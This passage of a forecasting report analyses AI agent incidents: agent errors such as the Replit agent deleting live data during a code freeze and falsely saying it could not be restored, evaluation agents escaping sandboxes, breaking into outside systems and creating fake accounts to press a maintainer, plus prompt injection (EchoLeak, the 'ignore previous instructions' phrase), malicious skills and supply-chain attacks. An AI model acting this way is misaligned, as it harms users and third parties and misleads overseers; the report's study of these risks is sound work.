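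## Harm that agents cause without an attacker

When an agent causes harm without being attacked, it is usually carrying out its assigned task. It has a legitimate goal and enough access to reach it, but something in its surroundings, called a hazard, makes an ordinary step dangerous. For example, running a test program is dangerous if the program writes to the live database. The agent takes the step because it helps with the task, and a filter for hostile text can't stop it because there is no hostile text.

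### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by chatting with Replit's coding agent. The project was under a code freeze, which meant nobody was allowed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

Lemkin's team had not realised that Replit's platform used one database for both development and the live site. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself, as Fortune (2025) reports.

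The false report could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. SaaStr calls the report deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the report may have been a bad guess. The agent also said it had panicked, but that is weak evidence of why it acted.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The company then separated development databases from live ones, made restoring data easier and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because it works even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions. SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the freeze depended on the model following instructions.

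### Four kinds of agent error

Of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that caused harm in the wild, Wang and colleagues attribute 61 to four causes:

| Cause | What the agent did | Harm in the wild | All 199 incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, account or amount | 23 | 25 | Claude Code removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community |
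| Unchecked authority | Took a drastic step that a human process would have held for approval | 21 | 27 | Coding agents put internal screenshots in public repositories |
| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 10 | 27 | An agent under test leaves its sandbox to look for the answers |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 | 8 | An agent changes a live system during a code freeze |

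The Replit deletion fits several of these causes. The agent broke the freeze, deleted live data during development work, and ran a destructive command without anyone's approval. The coders assigned each incident only one cause, and they chose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. The total for agent error is therefore more reliable than the split between its four causes.

Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents. Nearly all 25 caused harm, probably because harmless mistakes of this kind seldom make the news. Of the 27 goal-overreach incidents, 21 took place in AI companies' evaluations, where staff read the logs and can report overreach even when it harmed no one.

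A small mistake by an agent can cause a large financial loss. One agent with a cryptocurrency wallet meant to send 4 SOL, a modest sum, but got the unit wrong and sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

A news report can name a hazard without establishing that it caused the harm. To test this, Wang and colleagues built 108 offline replications of 96 reported incidents. All but two have at least one control, and the matched control keeps the same task and tools but lacks the blamed hazard. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

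Effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

The Replit replication tests whether routine work can delete live data when testing and the live site share a database. A user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's documentation mentions the shared database, and the tests recreate one of that database's tables, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The scenario differs from the original session, in which Replit's agent reportedly ran destructive commands after seeing empty results.

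After each session, a program checks the files, records, payments or sent messages to decide whether harm occurred, rather than relying on the agent's own report. The researchers ran five models, normally three times in each condition.

| Model | All replications | Controls | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
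| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% |

The figures are the shares of sessions that ended in harm, rounded to whole percentages. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, a difference of nearly 18 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the hazards cause the harm in these simulations. On all five models, replications without an attacker ended in harm more often than replications of prompt injection, though the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is only one percentage point.

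Some incidents were easy to reproduce. An OpenAI agent accessed health portals run by the Australian government, which began an investigation in September 2026. In a replication of that case, the five models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 control sessions. Across the five models, about half of the Replit sessions ended with the live records deleted, but neither GPT model deleted them in any reported session. GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 of its repeated runs.

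Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced 89% of the replications. This figure is much higher than the harm rate of 18–33% because it counts a replication as reproduced if any model, including older and weaker ones, caused the harm even once in any version of the replication. The five current models did not reproduce the harm in 51 of the 108 replications. Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 of those 51, including the $441,000 transfer, without any change to the replication, so current models may have stopped making some of the mistakes that made the news.

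None of these percentages is the chance that a working agent will cause harm, because every incident session contains a hazard. For agent error, the yearly rate per agent can be split into two factors:

r = e × c

Here e is the number of hazards an agent meets in a year, and c is the chance that it causes harm when it meets one. The replications estimate c. Suppose an agent does 2,000 tasks a year, one task in 1,000 contains a hazard, and the agent causes harm in 25% of those. It would meet 2 hazards and cause 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 incidents a year. If only one task in 10,000 contained a hazard, it would cause 0.05. Nobody has measured how common such hazards are in ordinary work, and that uncertainty matters more to the forecast than the difference between 18% and 33%.

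### Why the environment matters more than the model

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between root causes explain 18%, and differences between models explain 2%. The first two figures may overlap, since replications differ partly in their root causes. In 69 of the 108 replications, either all five models caused harm or none did.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents, also supports this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, so the same model can fail differently on the same task. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, but a user who approves each command could have refused it.

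Better models may still help despite the 2% figure, which compares only five models that were all current in 2026. Weaker models failed in places where these five did not. ROGUE-AI also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 replications. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15–35% for the other five models on the same 63. That comparison leaves out 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so the newer model's rate on the full set is unknown.

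If c falls by half with each generation of models while companies give agents ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents still rises fivefold. A forecaster who considers only improvements in models could therefore badly underestimate how many incidents agent error will cause.

### What leads to the harmful step

The researchers returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions. They had the same model choose that step again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one edit at a time, such as removing the user's request for the step or adding a warning. They treated an edit as pointing to a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

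At least one edit passed this test in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of those 118, the task had asked for the harmful step or pressed the agent towards it, or the agent had never seen the hazard. These 94 make up 80% of the explained sessions but only 45% of all sessions.

In another 42 sessions, the agent acted despite a visible warning, and no edit helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of these. Only 14 sessions were rare slips, where the same model usually chose a safe step on another try, so most harmful steps in the replications are repeatable.

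Agents that "never saw the hazard" sometimes had evidence of it on the screen. One replication is based on a user's complaint about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. The user's documents were stored in iCloud, and the computer held only empty placeholders for them. When the user asked the agent to reorganise the documents, it copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. A file listing would have shown sizes of zero bytes, but an agent has to recognise that this means the documents' contents are not in those files.

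In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model acting as judge found that the agent had read evidence of the hazard beforehand. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard as a risk.

### What a warning changed

If agents fail to recognise hazards, pointing them out should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on replications where a model had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions. For each model they used 7 to 11 replications, mostly without an attacker, and changed one thing at a time:

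| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note giving only the fact | 58–82% |
| Note giving the hazard and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |

In the Replit case, the full warning said that the tests would drop the live database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding this consequence to the bare fact accounted for most of the warning's effect, with harm falling from 58% of sessions to 1 session in 40. Repeating the user's rule reduced harm much less, perhaps because an agent can accept a rule against changing live data without realising that running a test would break it.

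Removing pressure from the task also reduced harm from some models, to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. An instruction to finish quickly may therefore contribute to harm, even when the user never asks for anything dangerous.

The experiment is better evidence about why agents fail than about how much harm warnings would prevent in practice, because whoever wrote the warnings already knew what would go wrong. A company has to know that its tests erase the live database before it can warn an agent, and by then it could move the tests instead. Tool makers are better placed to warn about hazards that recur across many customers. For instance, a file tool could recognise cloud placeholders and warn any agent that deleting them may destroy the only copy.

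### How far the replications carry over

The replications used simulated services and one common program for running the agents. To check whether real products behave differently, the researchers ran ten destructive-action replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI, with GPT-5.6-sol, and in Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without a person to approve actions in either. Each product repeated only one of the ten incidents, deleting iCloud documents in all three sessions. In the Replit case, both stopped to ask for permission.

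On these ten replications, the same two models caused harm about as often in the researchers' own program (3 and 4 of 30 sessions) as in the products (3 of 30 in each). The low rate therefore seems to come from these models and incidents rather than the change of program, so it is not good evidence that the simulation exaggerates the danger. Whether the same holds for payments, email or browsing is unknown.

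Three sessions also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. When none of the three results in harm, the study's method gives a 95% upper bound of 56% on the harm rate for that replication. A mistake that a model makes once in 1,000 sessions would almost certainly not appear in this test, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a million sessions. Many of the reported incidents may be rare mistakes of this kind.

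In 12 of the replications, including versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club deletions, no model reproduced the original incident, mostly because the public accounts leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful command. When a separate model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the original replications, the two versions agreed about whether the hazard caused harm in only 6 cases. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

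### When developers' own agents reach outside systems

In 2026, several AI developers and a government institute reported that agents had acted on outsiders' systems during testing. Nobody had attacked these agents, so the incidents resemble agent error, but the agents' tasks were often unlike those a normal customer would set.

The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity evaluations, in environments meant to be isolated. According to METR's investigation, which Wang and colleagues summarise, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined the attack. They reached internal datasets and service credentials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an agent broke into several outside computers over five days, apparently looking for answers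 to the test.

A small replication reproduced the first step, in which agents with an impossible task ask each other for help, but did not cover the break-in. Of 35 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that lacked something they needed, 11 posted requests on a shared message board. In a control whose configuration didn't list the board, none of the 70 agents posted. When a rule prohibited messaging, 39 of 50 agents without what they needed still posted. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack, so we can't tell from it how much the rule helped.

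After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In one incident the model accessed several hundred rows of live data, and in another a malicious package the model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, which suggests that victims also miss some harm from agents.

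Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open and the models had been told they were in a simulation. But in September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

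That change affects how a forecaster should code the incidents. The open connection made the harm possible, but the model's subsequent actions were the closer cause, so the closest-cause rule classes these cases as agent error. The evidence about warnings is mixed here too. Clues that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, while Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real.

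Some incidents arose from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on an outside server, submitting forms it should not have, and getting around access and tool restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

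In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions barred purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site's records listed the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

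The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 122 runs of one challenge, and in 10 of them agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

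Unlike most incident data, these tests include the total number of runs, so rates can be calculated, but the rates differ greatly. Anthropic's first review found serious incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, in AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, ran a single challenge many times and also counted less serious actions, whereas Anthropic's review covered a wide range of runs and looked for break-ins. Neither figure shows how often agents cause such incidents when doing office work.

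### Whether harm during testing counts

A hacked organisation suffers the same loss whether the agent was being tested or working for a customer, which is a good reason to count the Hugging Face break-in as realized harm to a third party. Some cases also fall between testing and deployment. For example, a developer that uses its own agents for internal work is operating them, much as any other company would.

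The main objection is that test conditions can differ greatly from normal use. The agents that broke into outside systems had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic and AISI ran them without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that one of its released safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic has an interest in reaching these conclusions, but the test conditions did differ from normal use.

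A reasonable compromise is to count a test only if someone outside it was harmed, list such cases separately, and leave the test's failure rate out of the forecast for ordinary agents. This rule includes the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents but excludes AISI's tests, because no real-world harm followed from them. The false police tip is a borderline case.

Excluding incidents that came from companies' evaluations would hardly change agent error's share of incidents. At least 4 of the 10 goal-overreach incidents with harm in the wild must have come from these evaluations, because only 6 goal-overreach incidents in the catalogue came from anywhere else. Even if all 10 came from evaluations and none involved an attacker, 52 of the remaining 62 incidents would have no attacker, or 84%, compared with 86% before. The effect on total loss could be much larger, since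 one break-in at a company like Hugging Face may cost more than dozens of deleted folders.

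## Prompt injection and malicious components

An attacker can often misuse an agent without the user's password, because the agent is already logged in. An agent that sorts mail can read all of it, and one that builds software can run programs. The attacker can use those permissions against the user through text the agent reads (prompt injection) or through software or instructions that someone installs (a malicious component).

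### How text becomes an action

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an injection works. When an employee asks Copilot for something, Copilot may retrieve the attacker's email along with other material. If the model follows the instructions in the email, it sends private data to the attacker. The title of the paper on EchoLeak calls it a "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues found no documented victim.

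Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved email as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Older software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database program, for instance, passes a customer's name through a separate channel from its commands, so it won't run the name "delete all records" as a command. Language models have no such channel. Developers can put markers around outside text and train a model to ignore instructions inside them, but the model must still read the text to do its job. The training makes the model less likely to follow those instructions but doesn't rule it out.

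Banning an assistant from following any instructions in emails would disrupt ordinary work, since people often ask it to do what a colleague's email requests. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem a company can "solve" and move on from.

The damage an injection can do depends on how the agent is set up. Help Net Security describes a rule of thumb that the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft, though an injection could still make the agent delete files. A forecast that treated every agent in use as exposed to theft by injection would therefore overstate the risk, because only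 some have all three abilities.

Some malicious components are ordinary malware. They run with the permissions of the agent's program as soon as someone installs or starts them, and may not involve the model. Others, such as malicious skills, work through the model. A skill is a package of plain-language instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Microsoft points out that a hostile component of this kind can change what an agent does without altering any program file. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so whoever wrote the skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions.

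### Why current models resist text better than components

In the ROGUE-AI replications by Wang and colleagues, prompt injection led current models to cause harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, depending on the model, while malicious or altered components did so in 49% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of the injection sessions but in 62% of the component sessions.

Twelve of the injection replications rebuild public exploits, including EchoLeak, against shipped products. They caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions across the five models. The hostile text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the models usually received the attack but didn't carry it out.

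The researchers later retried eight of the twelve exploits, in some cases after adding a product detail that the original reports had left out, such as the fact that several products automatically load images in the agent's reply, which can send data to an attacker without a click. Five of the eight exploits worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and zero to four worked on each of the five current models. Current models are therefore less resistant than 2 in 180 suggests, but more resistant than the older one. EchoLeak worked on none of the models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called the exploit's injected requests attacks and refused them.

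Malicious components succeed more often than prompt injections because the user asked for them. An email that tells an assistant to forward private files conflicts with the user's request, which gives the model a reason for suspicion. But when a user asks an agent to install a skill, following the skill's setup steps is the task. In one replication, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three sessions. In another, it sent mail each time through a server that secretly added a recipient. A model may be unable to detect this, because the server can add the recipient after the model has made a reasonable request.

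The component figures come from only 13 replications, or about 39 sessions per model. In two of them, a hostile mail server copies every message, so any mail the agent sends counts as harm. Those two results depend mostly on the server's behavior rather than the agent's, but a real user's data would still be leaked.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 did not require any decision by a model. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process, and LiteLLM's publishing token leaked through it. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two backdoored versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

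According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran its malware only when a program loaded the proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts, so installing the package was enough. Both searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers.

The usual figure of nearly 47,000 downloads in about three hours combines two different measurements. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads, but only over the first 46 minutes, which it took to be the whole period. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and that users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because it runs the index and removed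 the packages.

The number of downloads can be higher than the number of victims, because an automated build system can download a package many times a day, often onto a temporary machine with few secrets on it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified fixed versions of its packages. No public data shows how many organisations lost keys or what the thieves did with them.

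A bug exposed the malware. Each time Python started, the malware launched another copy of Python, which launched the malware again, until the copies overwhelmed the machine. Even so, the first report did not reach PyPI until 79 minutes after the upload. A more careful attacker might have collected keys for much longer.

Accounts differ on who carried out the attack. Help Net Security describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that needed no human direction after launch. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy and several other projects and reached another Python package, telnyx, three days later. Both accounts could be true if the campaign used the bot, but the claim that no human directed the attack after launch is less certain than the theft itself.

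PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use tokens stolen from one project's users to compromise the next project. If attackers empty a company's cloud account with a key stolen through LiteLLM, the closest-cause rule classes the harm as credential abuse. The tally's share for malicious components therefore leaves out some of the harm they lead to.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The best-documented campaign of malicious skills is ClawHavoc, which targeted ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site. Of these, 341 were malicious, and 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign.

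The skills had names like "solana-wallet-tracker" and "youtube-summarize-pro" and professional-looking documentation. Under "Prerequisites", the documentation listed a helper program to install first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac it was a script that fetched a program matching Atomic Stealer, malware that takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers seem to have been after cryptocurrency, since 111 of the skills were presented as cryptocurrency tools.

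Koi, which sells security software, did not report how many people installed the skills. Other surveys found that a much smaller proportion of skills were malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills by observing their behaviour. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three marketplaces for skills that hide a hostile purpose behind useful functions.

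| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February 2026 | more than 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |

The lowest share is probably an underestimate, because people reviewed only a sample of the skills the detector flagged. But most of the range seems to come from where and when researchers looked. ClawHub was an unusually bad marketplace in its first weeks, so its rate isn't representative of skills in general.

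These counts also represent very few independent attackers. A single actor accounts for 54.1% of the activity reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills and traced 81% of them to two accounts. One group starting or stopping could therefore change next year's total severalfold.

### Whether prompt injection drives most failures

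OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security attributes most agent security failures in production to prompt injection, according to Help Net Security. The weakness affects any agent that reads outside text, and no software update removes it. Microsoft's red team found that injection through outside content was the most reliable way to compromise an agent. A single successful injection could also plant instructions in an agent's memory that affected later sessions. In several tests, the whole attack ran without human action after someone had started the agent.

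However, the incident catalogues contain few real victims of prompt injection, which caused 2 of the 72 harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI. The best-known real attacks in Help Net Security's article don't support its headline either. LiteLLM and postmark-mcp were malicious components, and the attackers' earlier break-ins to open-source projects exploited misconfigured build systems.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A ClawHavoc skill contains text that tells an agent to install malware, which could reasonably be called prompt injection. Guo and colleagues use such a skill to show how injection has spread to this new format, but they also describe injection as nearly absent from their 703 skills, because they class 86.3% of those skills as fake dependencies. In this forecast, such skills are malicious components, since they were hostile from the start. Counting them as injections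 would make OWASP's position much easier to defend.

Few people are known to have suffered an attack like EchoLeak, where the hostile text arrives in an email or on a web page. Definitions don't explain why the number is so low. Victims may not notice these attacks, attackers may have easier options, or the defences may be working.

### Three explanations for the missing victims

Victims easily miss data theft, and detection can depend heavily on an attacker's mistake, as the discovery of LiteLLM's malware shows. Researchers are also more likely to find hostile components than hostile messages. Anyone can scan a malicious package in a public registry, and Guo and colleagues recovered deleted skills from the version histories of public repositories, whereas an injected email stays in a private mailbox. The catalogues therefore probably understate injections relative to components.

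Skill marketplaces offer some evidence that attackers have easier options than prompt injection. Injection should be especially convenient there, because a skill's author can write instructions straight into the agent's context. Yet most of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected used a fake dependency to install conventional malware, though two accounts published most of them, so this may reflect the preferences of only a few attackers. They also generated new malicious skills and tested them in a sandbox, where 94.5% of those with hostile code passed, compared with 75.8% of those relying on injected text. The real gap is probably wider, because an injection also passed if the agent recognised it and refused.

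Another weakness in this argument is that Guo and colleagues started from skills that others had already reported as malicious, so their collection may be missing some injection skills that nobody recognised. The detectors they tested were much worse at recognising injected text than hostile code. The best skill scanner caught 98.4% of the code attacks but missed far more of the injections.

Models' defences seem to have improved, since current models in the replications mostly refused public exploits that an older model often followed. Recognition of famous cases alone doesn't seem to explain this, because when Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident only 12 times out of 108. But nearly all the harm in the injection replications came from those that don't rebuild a public exploit, so resistance to published attacks may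 not extend to new ones. A real attacker can also reword a message after a refusal, as a red team does.

Many agents in 2025 presumably ran on models about as weak as GPT-4.1-mini, so better models can't explain that year's low count. If criminals had sent large numbers of these exploits, many should have worked. Vendors may have blocked some with defenses outside the model. If that doesn't explain the low count, either few criminals tried or few victims noticed.

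### Injection attempts on the live web

Two measurements from 2026 help show how often attackers attempt prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then removed tutorials and news articles that only discuss the technique. Including results from a smaller search of internet-facing servers, they found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

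Most of the prompt injections had aims other than theft. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the total.

The researchers also tested whether 13 models obeyed injected instructions, using 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where text came from, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

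About 8 in every million pages in the web crawl contained injections. At 1% compliance, an agent reading pages at random would follow an injection roughly once in 12 million pages, usually producing a silly answer. But agents don't read at random, and an attacker can place hostile text where a particular agent is likely to look.

Google published a similar search in April 2026, using monthly archives of two to three billion pages. It found mainly pranks, advice to AI summarisers, and attempts to promote businesses or keep agents away. A few pages had prompts meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the growth could be from a very small base.

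These results suggest that criminals have so far made little use of injection on public web pages. Google says this is because the attacks were difficult and compromised agents often failed to carry them out, but it expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated. Neither search covered email or private documents, where an attack like EchoLeak would take place, and Google's also missed most social media. Both searches started from known phrases, so they could miss an injection worded as a polite, plausible request.

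### What would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different things about the messages and documents that agents read:

| Main reason for few known victims | Hostile instructions in agents' inputs | Share that agents follow | Thefts found by searching old logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims do not notice | Many | Substantial | Many |
| Attackers have easier options | Few | High or low | Few |
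| Defences work | Many | Very small | Few |

Email providers and companies that run agents could fill in this table from their own records. Searching old mail for attacks that later became public would be particularly useful, similar to the search Bilge and Dumitraş ran for zero-days. They could also compare customers on older and newer models. If defences account for most of the missing victims, agents on older models should have lost more data under similar attacks.

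Companies could also look for silent theft without waiting for anyone to publish logs. They could put fake passwords in documents that only their agents read, then watch for attempts to use them. An attempt would reveal a leak even if the agent's records looked normal, though investigators would still have to work out whether an injection, a malicious component or an ordinary intruder had caused it.

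## How attackers' costs and profits shape the mix

If criminals neglect prompt injection because they have easier options, comparing what each kind of attack costs and earns should show it. If those costs or earnings change, criminals could switch methods faster than past incidents would suggest, so a forecast can't rely on incident counts alone.

This reasoning applies only to attackers who want money. A spy agency may spend more to read one ministry's mail than any criminal could earn from it. Nobody profits from agent errors, but their share of the total harm still falls if harm from attacks grows faster.

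### When an attack pays

On average, an attack makes money when

T × s × v > F + T × c

T is the number of targets, s is the chance that the attack works on a given target, and v is what the attacker earns from each success. F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, and c is the cost per target. The value v can be much smaller than the victim's loss, as when an intruder wrecks a server to steal a key worth $50.

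In an example with invented figures, a gang can attack 100,000 people either by trying stolen passwords or by emailing hidden instructions to their AI assistants. Only 1% of these people have an assistant that reads mail and can make payments. The hidden instructions work on 5% of those assistants, so the email attack succeeds against 0.05% of all targets.

| | Stolen passwords | Prompt injection, 1% have a paying agent | Prompt injection, 3% have a paying agent |
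|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Value per success | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Fixed cost | $5,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of all targets | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| *Profit* | $85,000 | $9,000 | $109,000 |

When 1% of people have an AI agent that can make payments, prompt injection is profitable, but a gang with time for only one campaign would still choose to steal passwords. Injection becomes more profitable than stealing passwords once slightly more than 2.5% of people have such an agent. This can happen without any improvement in the technique, so the small number of known victims so far is a poor reason to expect few in 2028.

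Even if the injection cost nothing to develop, it would earn $49,000, well below the $85,000 from passwords.

Fixed costs matter more when there are few targets. Suppose 500 companies run an agent framework, and an exploit for it would break into the servers of 20% of them and yield keys worth $300 from each company. The revenue would be $30,000, so an exploit that costs $50,000 to develop would lose money, while one that costs $5,000 would make a $25,000 profit. Cheaper exploits therefore make it profitable to attack platforms that were previously too small.

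### What the economics of security predicts for agents

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that systems often stay insecure because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses when those systems fail. One of his examples is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

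For agents, this predicts that weaknesses will last longest where those who could fix them don't bear the losses. A marketplace that doesn't check the skills it lists, for example, loses little when a malicious skill empties a user's wallet. The large share of malicious skills on ClawHub in its first weeks fits this prediction, but a new site with a small staff might have had the same problem even if it had paid for the losses.

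Anderson's argument helps explain why weaknesses persist, but not why criminals leave most of them alone. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users come to no visible harm each year, although many have weak defences. They point out that someone who attacks millions of people needs a method that pays across all of them. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Their argument conflicts with security experts' usual assumption that an attacker will find a target's weakest point.

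An injection that works on only one company's assistant is like guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. The theory predicts that researchers will demonstrate many such attacks but criminals will use few of them. ROGUE-AI contains more demonstrated injections than harmful ones, which fits this prediction well, though undetected thefts could also explain the gap.

Some attackers pick individual victims instead. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this pays only if a few people have very high value and the attacker can see who they are. An attacker usually can't tell from outside whether an agent can pay suppliers or only book meeting rooms. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) concludes that criminals need either attacks whose costs scale well or an efficient way to find viable targets.

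An attacker uploads a malicious skill once and doesn't have to look for victims who own cryptocurrency, since someone who installs "solana-wallet-tracker" probably does. This may be why so many of the malicious skills on ClawHub posed as cryptocurrency tools.

### Why attackers keep using old methods

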